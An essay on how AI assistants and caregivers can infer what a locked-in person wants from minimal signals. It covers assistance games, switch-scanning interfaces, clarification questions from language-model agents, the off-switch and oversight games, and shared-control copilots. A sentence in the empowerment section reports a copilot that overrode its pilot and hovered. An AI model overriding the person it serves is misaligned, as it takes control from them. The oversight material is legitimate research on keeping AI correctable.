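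*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to infer people's goals from their behaviour in a simulated home. The model lists several possible goals with probabilities, and it gets a higher reward in training when those goals make the person's actions likely. It shortened tasks for 12 volunteers by about a fifth, while the same model without this training shortened them by 2.6 per cent. In simulations, the benefit fell by nearly half when the model could keep only one guess at a time. The method does not model people reasoning about the assistant, so it is still a literal reading of their actions.

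Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe an assistant that interprets instructions pragmatically without long chains of reasoning about what it and the person expect of each other. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. If she asks for "the red key" when there are several, the assistant picks the one that suits where she is heading.

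Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify an error that matters for anyone who depends on help. An assistant that treats its own behaviour as part of the shared plan may infer from its inaction so far that the person must want something she can do alone. A caregiver could similarly conclude that the woman doesn't need a blanket because nobody has brought her one. They prevent this error by updating the assistant's belief about the person's goal only on what the person does.

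*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well two players can learn to cooperate if they start without a common language. In every round the principal has a new goal and takes an action, which serves as a signal. The assistant responds, and both see the reward. With 100 goals, two signals and 100 responses, the principal has 2^100 ways to assign signals to goals and the assistant has 10,000 ways to assign responses to signals, which makes 2^100 × 10,000 possible pairs of strategies.

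Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods that run in a reasonable time and, in the long run, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that, if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

The proof of this limit uses games in which the principal's actions do nothing except signal, as Lisa's do. Suppose a woman has ten signals, and each possible response from her caregiver would satisfy a different set of her wishes. The caregiver has to choose one response for each signal that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists already knew that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best solution is hard.

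Computing the best use of the signals is hard only when there are many of them. With two signals and 100 possible responses, a computer could immediately check all 4,950 pairs of responses. For someone who can make only one movement, the main obstacle is instead that two signals can distinguish so few wishes.

### One movement and a familiar partner

None of these experiments tested a principal who could make only one movement. For such a person, the assumption of noisy rationality can be dangerous, because it implies that mistakes become rarer as they become more serious. Under this assumption, someone who answers correctly 86.6 per cent of the time when a mistake loses one unit of value would answer correctly 97.7 per cent of the time when it loses two. This may be true of mistakes due to inattention, since people can concentrate harder when a question matters. But involuntary muscle twitches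 will be as frequent during a question about life support as during one about tea. An assistant that measured a person's reliability on trivial questions and then relied on this model would be overconfident about their answers to serious ones.

Involuntary movement also weakens the pragmatic reading. Suppose the principal in the block game intends to inform the assistant, but 13.4 per cent of her moves come out as the opposite of what she meant. With the 20 per cent prior, the probability that a block beside the stack means A is now 62 per cent. An assistant that ignored the slips would be certain, but wrong 38 per cent of the time when it saw this move. Lazarski and Fisac leave very unlikely moves, such as putting a block far from the others, out of their analysis, and note that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. A robot would have no such reason to lose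 confidence if a spasm looked the same as a deliberate signal.

A designer can fix part of this by adding a constant rate of involuntary movement, measured with questions whose answers are known. Fatigue is harder to account for because it changes that rate during a conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the assistant learn a person's rationality parameter from behaviour, but they treat the parameter as fixed throughout a task. Modelling a tired person would require a parameter that can fall within minutes, and each answer used to estimate it would tire the person further.

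An AI can also misread inaction. In one version of Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a person who wants soup waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that the goal is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. That inference is reasonable when the person could easily have acted. But a locked-in man who doesn't respond when his caregiver reaches for the television may be content with the programme, asleep, or saving his strength for something more important.

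Someone who knows a person well has information that a general model of people lacks. Suppose the woman who stares cross-eyed at her nose does so nine times out of ten when it needs cleaning and one time in a hundred otherwise, and her husband knows this. If he starts from a 5 per cent chance that her nose needs cleaning, her stare raises this to 83 per cent. The models could use such figures, but someone would have to collect them for each person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their simulated person on pooled recordings of five people, and Milli and Dragan found large differences between individuals even in a simple grid.

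Partners also settle what a signal means by talking about it. Fisac and colleagues point out that a pragmatic reading may have more than one stable solution. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the pair can succeed just as well with the colours swapped, as long as both expect it. A patient and caregiver who agree on a code don't have to guess. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that agreeing beforehand also speeds up learning. If the players start with a shared code for announcing changes of strategy, halving their average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The researchers' general method, which needs no shared code, is guaranteed to halve the shortfall only with about sixteen times as many.

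In their model, the assistant also sees the reward after every round. A caregiver has no such score, and must also work out whether the last response was right from the person's face, a further question, or whether the signal comes again.

The largest difference is that an assistance game fixes the principal's possible actions before play begins, while partners such as relatives notice a new movement, try treating it as a message, and drop an old one when it becomes unreliable. The Norwegian man with the letter board switched to an eye movement when electrodes missed his eyebrow twitch. An assistant built only to watch for eyebrow twitches would have missed the woman staring at her nose until someone added that movement to its list.

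## Choosing what to ask and whether to ask

A caregiver who can't tell why the woman pushed her cup can ask her. Each answer takes her some effort, so the caregiver has to decide which question to ask next and when to stop.

### Reading out the options

In partner-assisted scanning, the method Lisa's caregiver used, a partner goes through a list and the person signals when the partner reaches the right item. *Promoting Communication on the Fly for Students with Significant Disabilities, Including Deaf-Blindness* (Hanser, 2007) recommends it when a person's communication device is out of reach or lacks the right vocabulary. The partner can speak, show or sign the options, or present them by touch.

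The list can consist of needs or letters. Patient Provider Communication's *Letter Boards* describes how to spell with a patient who finds it hard to point. The partner and patient first agree on a signal for yes, and the partner asks the patient to think of a short message, ideally one word. The partner then points to each row of letters and asks whether the first letter is in it. When the patient signals yes, the partner says the row aloud to check it, then goes through its letters.

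Kaufmann, Holz and Kübler (2013), in *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use*, describe a 46-year-old Italian woman who spelled this way. A stroke had left her locked in seven years earlier, and she raised her eyes for yes and lowered them for no. Her partner said "first, second, third, fourth" until she chose a group, then read out the letters in it. The first group held the vowels, and the other three held the consonants in alphabetical order. If all 21 letters were equally likely, she would hear an average of 5.7 options per letter, compared with 11 if her partner recited the whole alphabet. The real average would be lower because vowels are common in Italian.

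Putting the most common letters first also saves effort. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) by blinking his left eyelid while a helper recited an alphabet that began E, S, A, R, I, N. E is the most common letter in French, and he reached it after one question instead of the five that alphabetical order would require.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a human partner can also repeat a scan after an unclear answer, suggest a likelier letter from what they know of the person's life, or notice that the person is distracted. But the method works only while a partner is there. The Italian woman told the researchers that she had once been in pain and could not call for help because she had no partner with her. They gave her software that read out the same groups of letters and detected her eye movements through electrodes. After eight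 minutes of calibration she spelled several words without an error, but the researchers warned that using her eye muscles so often might tire her too much.

### Scanning by computer

Most computer programs for people with a single switch copy the partner's method. The person may operate the switch by pressing a button, puffing air or blinking. The program highlights the rows of a grid in turn until the person clicks, then highlights the items in that row in turn until they click again. *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker et al., 2022) cites earlier work showing that people with motor impairments typically write 0.3 to 2.9 words a minute this way. A faster scan saves time but causes more wrong selections.

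*Fast and flexible selection with a single switch* (2009) introduced Nomon, which uses Bayes' rule instead of a grid. Every option on the screen has a small clock beside it. The hands all turn at the same speed but start at different positions. The person watches the clock next to the option they want and clicks when its hand passes noon. Each click makes the options whose hands were near noon more probable. Nomon then moves the hands so that those of the most likely options are far apart, and the person clicks again. Nomon selects an option once that option's probability is high enough. It takes its prior from a language model that predicts the next letter or word, and learns how early or late each person tends to click.

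Bonaker and colleagues compared Nomon with row-column scanning over ten sessions. Their 13 main participants had no disability, so the researchers slowed them down by having them click with side-to-side head movements in front of a webcam. By the end, they typed 3.1 words a minute with Nomon and 2.7 with scanning, and 12 of the 13 preferred Nomon. They also clicked about 10 per cent more often with Nomon, which could matter more than speed to someone who finds each click exhausting. When they chose among 60 pictures, with no language model to help, Nomon was 36 per cent faster but needed 3.5 clicks per picture, compared with 2.2 for scanning.

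The only disabled participant, who has spinal muscular atrophy, reached 4.1 words a minute with Nomon after 80 minutes of practice. They reported typing 13 words a minute with their own row-column system, which they had used for years and filled with personal abbreviations. The comparison is unfair to Nomon, but it suggests how much a prior fitted to one person can save.

Dasher is a writing program in which the person steers through nested boxes, one for each possible next letter. It makes the boxes for likelier letters larger so that they are easier to reach. In *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction*, MacKay describes it as text compression run in reverse, and compares writing with it to finding the right book in a library of all possible books. People usually steer with their eyes or a pointer, but *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) cites an expert who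 used one button to write ten words a minute with 0.4 clicks per letter.

Dasher's language model needs about two bits to identify a letter, so each of the expert's clicks supplied roughly five bits. A click can carry this much because its timing also conveys information. Someone who twitches involuntarily or can't time a movement loses most of this advantage.

*ColorCode* (Daly, 2022) presents a program for people who can make two different movements but can't time them. It colours every key on a screen red or blue, and the person presses the button that matches the colour of the key they want. The program then updates the probability that each key is the intended one, recolours the keys and repeats this until one key's probability reaches 95 per cent. It estimates the person's error rate during use and requires more presses from someone who makes more mistakes. It also includes an undo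 key, whose starting probability is the chance that the last selection was wrong.

In simulations without errors, ColorCode needed 2.07 presses per letter. The minimum was 1.73 with its language model, and would be 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally likely. Nobody had yet tried it on a real user. Language models' predictions help less with unusual words. Bonaker and colleagues found that Nomon users slowed from 3.5 words a minute to 2.3 when a phrase contained one word outside the program's 100,000-word vocabulary.

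### The most informative question

Suppose a caregiver thinks that a locked-in woman wants one of six things, and that she answers without error.

| Need | Prior | Questions if the caregiver asks in this order |
|---|---|---|
| A drink | 40% | 1 |
| Turning over | 25% | 2 |
| The television | 15% | 3 |
| A blanket | 10% | 4 |
| Her glasses | 5% | 5 |
| The window open | 5% | 5 |

The last two needs both take five questions, because a fifth "no" leaves only the window. Weighting each number of questions by the need's prior gives an average of 2.25, and no other sequence of yes/no questions has a lower average. Huffman's method, a standard way to build the shortest code, shows why. It joins the two least likely options into a group, treats the group as one option, and repeats. Here the glasses and the window form a group of 10 per cent, which joins the blanket, then the television, then turning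 over, and finally the drink. Reversing these steps gives the order in the table.

If all six needs were equally likely, asking about them one at a time would take 3.33 questions on average. The caregiver should then ask whether she wants one of the first three and keep splitting the half that contains her need, which would take 2.67. Asking about groups therefore works better unless the caregiver knows the person well.

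*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal, in bits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

gain = H(goal) − average of H(goal after the answer), where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The sum runs over the candidate goals. For the six needs, H is 2.20 bits at the start, which is why 2.25 questions is close to the minimum. When answers are yes or no and error-free, the gain depends only on the chance of a yes, and is largest when that chance is one half. Asking whether she wants a drink gains 0.97 bits, while asking whether she wants either a drink or a blanket gains a full bit, because the chance of a yes is then 50 per cent.

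But the more informative question is the worse one to start with. If the caregiver opens with "a drink or a blanket" and then continues as well as possible, they need 2.35 questions on average instead of 2.25. This is because asking about the drink alone ends the conversation 40 per cent of the time, while the either-or question always needs a follow-up. An assistant that maximizes the gain from each question separately will sometimes ask more questions than necessary.

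Errors weaken this objection. They reduce the gain from every question, just as they reduce a signal's capacity. The question about the drink gains 0.42 bits at 86.6 per cent reliability and 0.11 at 70 per cent. One answer then rarely settles anything, so a question that might end the conversation has less advantage. Daly tried both approaches in ColorCode. Choosing colours by Huffman's method took slightly fewer presses when the simulated user made no mistakes, but dividing the probability evenly between the colours worked better when the user made some.

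### Whether an answer is worth its cost

A caregiver asks questions to work out the right thing to do, but even an informative answer may not change what they do. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant is expected to act if it asks first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate this in *Value of Information*. They take the expected value of the best action after each possible answer, average over the answers, and subtract the expected value of the best action available now. They then subtract a penalty for asking. If no question has a positive value after the penalty, the assistant stops asking and takes the action that seems best given what it already believes.

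Suppose that meeting the woman's need is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth −1, doing nothing is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the caregiver is more than 50 per cent sure that the action is right. Bringing a drink without asking has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a caregiver who doesn't ask should do nothing.

If the caregiver asks one question, about the drink, and the woman's answers are perfect, she says yes 40 per cent of the time and gets her drink. After a no, the likeliest need is turning over, at 42 per cent, which isn't enough to act on. The question is therefore worth 0.4, or 0.30 after its cost. With answers that are 86.6 per cent reliable, the caregiver will sometimes bring a drink she doesn't want:

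- She wants a drink and the caregiver sees a yes: 0.4 × 0.866 ≈ 0.35
- She wants something else and the caregiver sees a yes: 0.6 × 0.134 ≈ 0.08
- Value of asking: 0.35 − 0.08 ≈ 0.27

| Reliability of the answer | Value of information | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 86.6% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0 |

When her signal is 70 per cent reliable, the benefit of her answer exactly equals the burden of giving it. A question worth asking one person may be pointless to ask another who bears the same burden but whose signal is less reliable.

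This measure also ranks the questions differently. With perfect answers, the either-or question about the drink and the blanket gains more information than the question about the drink, but its net value is only 0.20. A yes leaves the caregiver 80 per cent sure about the drink instead of certain, and a no leaves them exactly undecided about whether turning her over is worth the risk.

These figures value each question on its own, but a question can also be valuable because it leads to others. If the answers were always correct, a caregiver who kept asking down the list until they found the need would net 1 − 0.225, or about 0.78. A caregiver who looked only one question ahead would do equally well in that case, because the next question is still worth asking after every no.

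Looking only one question ahead can do harm when mistakes are serious. Suppose the penalty for the wrong act is 5 instead of 1, and the woman's answers are 86.6 per cent reliable. The caregiver must now be more than 83 per cent sure before acting, but one yes raises the probability that she wants the drink to only 81 per cent. Since neither answer would change what the caregiver does, the first question seems worthless, and an assistant that looks only one question ahead will never ask it. Two yeses would raise the probability to 97 per cent if the errors are independent, and a caregiver who planned to ask again after a yes would have a net gain of about 0.10. Dong and colleagues look one question ahead, so an assistant using their method with an unreliable signal could stay silent when mistakes matter most.

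The caregiver has another option, which is to start bringing the drink and let her object, as the next section discusses.

### What language-model agents do

Agents built on language models seldom strike this balance without help. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could usually do and removed one or two pieces of information from each, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They made 285 such tasks and ran agents on them to check whether each gap mattered. The agents could ask questions of a language model that played the user and answered only about the missing information. The table shows how often three agents asked questions and how many percentage points their success rate rose when they could ask. An agent succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts did.

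| Agent's model | Asked, office and web tools | Gain | Asked, software repairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of attempts | 32 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0% | −1 |

A language model that graded the conversations flagged unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. The grader most often flagged Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little. With the office and web tools, Sonnet gained as much as GPT-5.2 from fewer questions, so some of GPT-5.2's were probably unnecessary. On the software repairs, though, GPT-5.2's extra questions helped. Whether it asks too much depends on how much a question burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues leave out of their scores. These models all date from late 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

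A sentence in the instructions can change how often an agent asks. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that its user was waiting to help. When told that the user was very busy, it asked only 124 and still kept about two thirds of the benefit, so the questions it dropped must have been less useful on average than those it kept.

Smaller models may be worse at judging which clarifying questions to leave out. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a model with seven billion parameters answered questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous because they left out details such as the year. When the model was told to decide for itself whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41 per cent of the clear questions and only 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Imitating good examples improved its answers, but it then never asked for clarification.

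The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with two extra rewards. The first rewarded it for asking for clarification when the user's question was ambiguous and penalized it for asking when the question was clear. The second depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Without the first reward it seldom asked, and without the second its requests were less useful.

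Even the trained model would make many unnecessary requests for clarification. Only 16 per cent of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate about three in five of its requests would concern questions that were already clear. This would bother someone who answers by blinking, even if a user at a keyboard hardly minded.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to question people who report software faults. They removed details from real reports, let the model ask one set of questions, and passed the replies to a separate agent that attempted the repair. The results on 250 reports were:

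| Who asked | Repairs that worked | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained their model by rewarding questions that the report had not already answered, that fitted the fault, that the user could answer, and that sought the details most closely linked to successful repairs. When they dropped the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions per report, but only 24.4 per cent of repairs worked, barely better than with no questions at all. They attribute this to useless replies cluttering the information given to the repair agent. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer, while the trained model asked none.

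Deng and colleagues used information gain as the reward. Calculating it exactly would mean considering every goal a customer might have and every reply they might give, so they instead measured how much each reply raised the probability that the model gave to the customer's actual goal. They tested a small model that could interrupt a customer-service agent to ask a question. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent completed 14.9 per cent of tasks, slightly fewer than it completed without any questions. After training, it asked only 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8 per cent, a small improvement.

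Some methods need no training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), an agent separately reports how confident it is in its next action and how confident it is that the request is complete. It asks for clarification only when its confidence that the request is complete is low. Similarly, a caregiver who doesn't know how to fix a jammed window should look at the window, because asking the woman again whether she wants it open won't help.

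Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and then calculated the value of each question directly. They tested this on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopping from vague requests. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so it justified more questions. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned only the alternatives to each task and penalty for asking.

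The method did worst when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one test that combined the animals and the diseases, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. In principle, the method should have stopped asking before its score fell below zero. Errors in the models' probabilities may explain this, since the researchers found them less accurate for diseases than for animals. An assistant that overestimates how much it will learn from an answer will ask too many questions, and this matters most for people who find answering hardest.

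### When only yes or no comes back

Most of the users in these experiments were language models that had the missing information. They replied immediately, in words, and did not tire. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their user was unusually cooperative. The experiments are a reasonable guide to questioning the software developer, who can reply in sentences and mainly dislikes interruptions, but they are much less useful for working out how to question Lisa.

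A reply in words can carry as much information as many yes/no answers. A short phrase that picks out one of 100 equally likely possibilities supplies 6.6 bits. Someone who answers only yes or no, with 86.6 per cent reliability, would need at least 16 answers to supply as much. At a penalty of 0.1 each, those answers subtract 1.6, which is more than the right act is worth in the example of the six needs. A question that an agent should clearly ask a developer may therefore not be worth asking Lisa until someone has narrowed the possibilities.

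The form of the question matters too. In the conversations that Pu and colleagues studied, the most common fault was combining several questions into one. A developer can answer each part separately, but if a caregiver asks Lisa whether she is cold or wants the window shut, and she raises her eyebrow, the caregiver won't know which she meant, or whether she meant both. Lisa can't answer open questions such as "what's wrong?" until she starts spelling, so the assistant has to supply the options, and its choice of options can influence what she says.

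Fatigue affects the order of the questions as well as their number. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they call a first approximation. Suppose instead that the penalty doubles each time, from 0.1 for the first answer to 0.2 for the second and 0.4 for the third. A caregiver who asks about the six needs one at a time, and gets perfect answers, should now give up after three questions, for an expected net benefit of 0.44. If the caregiver starts by asking whether the woman wants either a drink or to be turned over, two answers are enough 65 per cent of the time and three are always enough. The expected net benefit rises to 0.56. This order takes slightly more questions on average, 2.35 instead of 2.25, but avoids the long runs that exhaust her.

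Tired people also make more mistakes. If the woman's reliability fell from 86.6 to 70 per cent during a conversation, the question about the drink would lose all its value by the end. Asking a question early therefore has the drawback of making later answers less reliable. A caregiver who knows that the woman tires quickly should ask about pain before the television, even if the television is the more likely concern.

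All the calculations so far assume that what she wants is on the list. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't, and the six priors shrink in proportion, then after five noes there is a 69 per cent chance that she wants something not on the list. Under the earlier assumption, the caregiver would have opened the window at that point without asking. Asking about the window first adds very little work, since the caregiver needs this sixth question only about one time in seven.

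Errors make a missing option harder to notice. If she wants something unlisted and answers with 86.6 per cent reliability, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of her six noes will look like a yes. A caregiver who stops at the first apparent yes will bring her something she does not want, and may believe that she asked for it. Repeating the question after each apparent yes, and accepting the answer only if she gives it again, reduces the chance of this mistake to about 10 per cent.

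The list should therefore end with "something else". If she chooses it, the caregiver should switch to letters so that she can spell out a wish nobody listed, as Lisa did. ColorCode and Nomon also let users spell out such wishes, as long as every letter stays available alongside the predictions.

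## Acting while the goal is uncertain

A caregiver usually has to stop asking before all doubt is gone, because the woman tires or the decision can't wait. The caregiver can then act on the most likely wish or do nothing. Less risky ways to act include proposing something and letting her veto it, starting with a step that suits several of her possible wishes, and making it easier for her to get what she wants herself.

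### Letting the person veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot would let a human stop it. In the game, the robot is considering an act but doesn't know what it is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a caregiver thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a locked-in woman wants the window open. Opening it is worth 1 if she does and −2 if she doesn't.

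- Open it without asking: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2
- Do nothing: 0
- Propose it, if her answers are perfect: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Propose it, if her answers are 86.6 per cent reliable: 0.6 × 0.866 − 0.4 × 0.134 × 2 ≈ 0.41

If her answers are less than about 57 per cent reliable, proposing it is worse than doing nothing.

The gain from waiting is the value of information about a single proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the better choice, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

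When the human makes mistakes, the result also depends on how confident the robot is. If the caregiver is 95 per cent sure that the woman wants the window open, opening it at once is worth 0.85, while waiting for an answer that is 86.6 per cent reliable is worth only 0.81. A caregiver whose confidence is justified will do better on average by not waiting. But if the caregiver is wrong to be so confident, acting at once takes away the woman's chance to correct the mistake.

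Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of a correction).

The slope is how fast the human's chance of allowing the act rises with the act's value. A correction is any choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections happened at random. If a developer approved 97 per cent of proposals regardless of merit, the slope would be zero and waiting could not help. In the window example, waiting would then be worth about −0.19.

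*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot overseen by a human who makes mistakes will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. But more uncertainty isn't always better. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

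They also argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the child couldn't judge when to use it. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. They are right about the adult's judgement, but their formula doesn't distinguish poor judgement from a poor signal. A spasm that looks like a veto lowers the value of waiting just as a bad decision would.

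The remedies differ, however. If the woman's errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers raises her reliability from 86.6 to 95 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.90, so even the confident caregiver should wait, as long as the burden on her of giving the extra answers is no greater than the 0.05 gain.

The off-switch game involves one decision, while *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a series of them. At each step an AI agent either acts or asks, and a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. First, when either player gains from changing their own behaviour, a shared measure of success must rise by exactly the same amount. Second,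 the human must not benefit simply from being asked more often.

The second condition seems to suit someone who finds answering exhausting. But locked-in people told van Balen and colleagues that others talk about them instead of to them, so they may value being asked even when the answer is predictable.

In one test, an agent learned a route across a grid, and researchers then put lava in its way. The simulated human didn't know where the agent was going and could only replace its move with a random safe one. After training, the agent still reached its goal and no longer entered the lava. A principal can therefore prevent harm without being able to say what the assistant should do instead.

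In the main test, language models acted as both players. The agent had incomplete instructions for tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, it asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and at 3.9 per cent of the safe ones.

How often an agent should ask depends on the penalties the designer chooses. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) shows that asking is worthwhile only if the correction is worth more than the combined penalty for asking and overseeing. In the lava test, the penalty was 50 for entering the lava and 0.2 for asking and overseeing together, so asking was worthwhile if it prevented a chance of harm above 0.4 per cent. If answering were a tenth as bad for Lisa as the harm it might prevent, the assistant should ask only when that chance was above 10 per cent.

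### Moving before the goal is clear

A robot arm can start moving before the person's goal is certain. Suppose a woman's cup and glasses are on the left of a table and her book is on the right. The robot's software estimates a 40 per cent chance that she wants the book and a 30 per cent chance for each of the others. The arm should start to the left, even though the book is the most likely single object. Moving 10 centimetres left has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the arm closer to what she wants and a 40 per cent chance of taking it further away, so the expected progress is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 centimetres. The arm can choose between the cup and the glasses later, when she has sent more signals.

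In the notation of assistance games, the arm chooses the movement a that maximizes

Σ b(θ) × Q(s, a; θ),

where b(θ) is again the probability of each goal and Q the total reward to expect after the movement. While several goals remain likely, the rule favours movements that suit most of them, and as one goal becomes much more likely than the rest, the arm commits to it.

Many systems that share control use a simpler formula, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give as

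command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command.

The person has full control when α is 0, and the machine has full control when α is 1. Designers often make α rise as the machine becomes more confident about the goal. But if the person steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, the average of their commands may lead straight into it. The first rule avoids this by comparing the results of whole movements.

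*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee et al., 2024) tested shared control with three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down, all wearing EEG caps. The man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, and a decoder turned these four states into movements of a cursor. He had to move the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. An AI copilot used the cursor's path to estimate how likely each target was to be the one he wanted, and pulled the cursor towards each target in proportion to that probability.

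The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the healthy participants hit 2.1 times as many targets a minute and the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time the cursor took to first touch the target, but it cut the median time the cursor then took to settle there from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The copilot therefore helped most at the end of a movement, when it had the most evidence about the goal.

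A second copilot helped participants move blocks with a robot arm. It found the blocks and their destinations with a camera, and picked up or put down a block automatically when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the right kind of place. The supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the results for moving a single block:

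| | With copilot | Without copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 10 of 32 attempts | 0 of 32 |
| Healthy participants | 63 of 80 | 25 of 80 |

The man did much better at a longer task, in which he moved four blocks to four places in a set order. Over seven attempts, 93 per cent of the blocks ended up in the right place, and the median attempt took about six and a half minutes. In the single-block task, a wrong choice counted as a failure, and he had only 40 seconds of movement. In the longer task he could put a wrong block back and try again, which probably explains much of the difference.

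UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says that the paralyzed participant could not complete the arm task without AI, but the study's supplement lists unaided attempts only for the single block.

The evidence also comes from only one paralysed person, who still had the use of his arms. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but the decoder did not work well on their attempted leg movements. The copilots were also given all the possible goals in advance. A copilot given only nine targets will pull a person away from a tenth. If it finishes every movement, it may be unclear whose choice it carried out.

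### Keeping options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that doesn't try to guess the person's goal. It tries to increase their *empowerment*, which is the channel capacity between what they do and what happens afterwards:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state).

I is the number of bits the actions provide about the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If actions have predictable effects, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the person can reach. A person who can reach any of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment.

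Du and colleagues simulated a person in the middle of a grid, trapped by four blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared an assistant that tried to increase the person's empowerment with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
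| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so neither made progress. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block away.

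Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could not see the landing site. Adding a reward for keeping the craft controllable raised the success rate from 17 to 33 per cent. When the researchers made this reward too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. (They used a rough substitute for empowerment, the variety of places the craft could end up, because the true value takes too long to calculate.)

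Giving someone what they want can mean reducing their options. Hovering keeps every landing site available, but the craft never lands. A caregiver who settles the woman for the night and turns off the light reduces what she can do for the next eight hours, but that may be exactly what she wants.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actual behaviour, rather than everything they could do, influences later states. The paper proves that increasing it guarantees the person a certain average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead. But the proof assumes that the person's goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable in time. The first assumption doesn't fit someone with settled habits and a few strong wishes.

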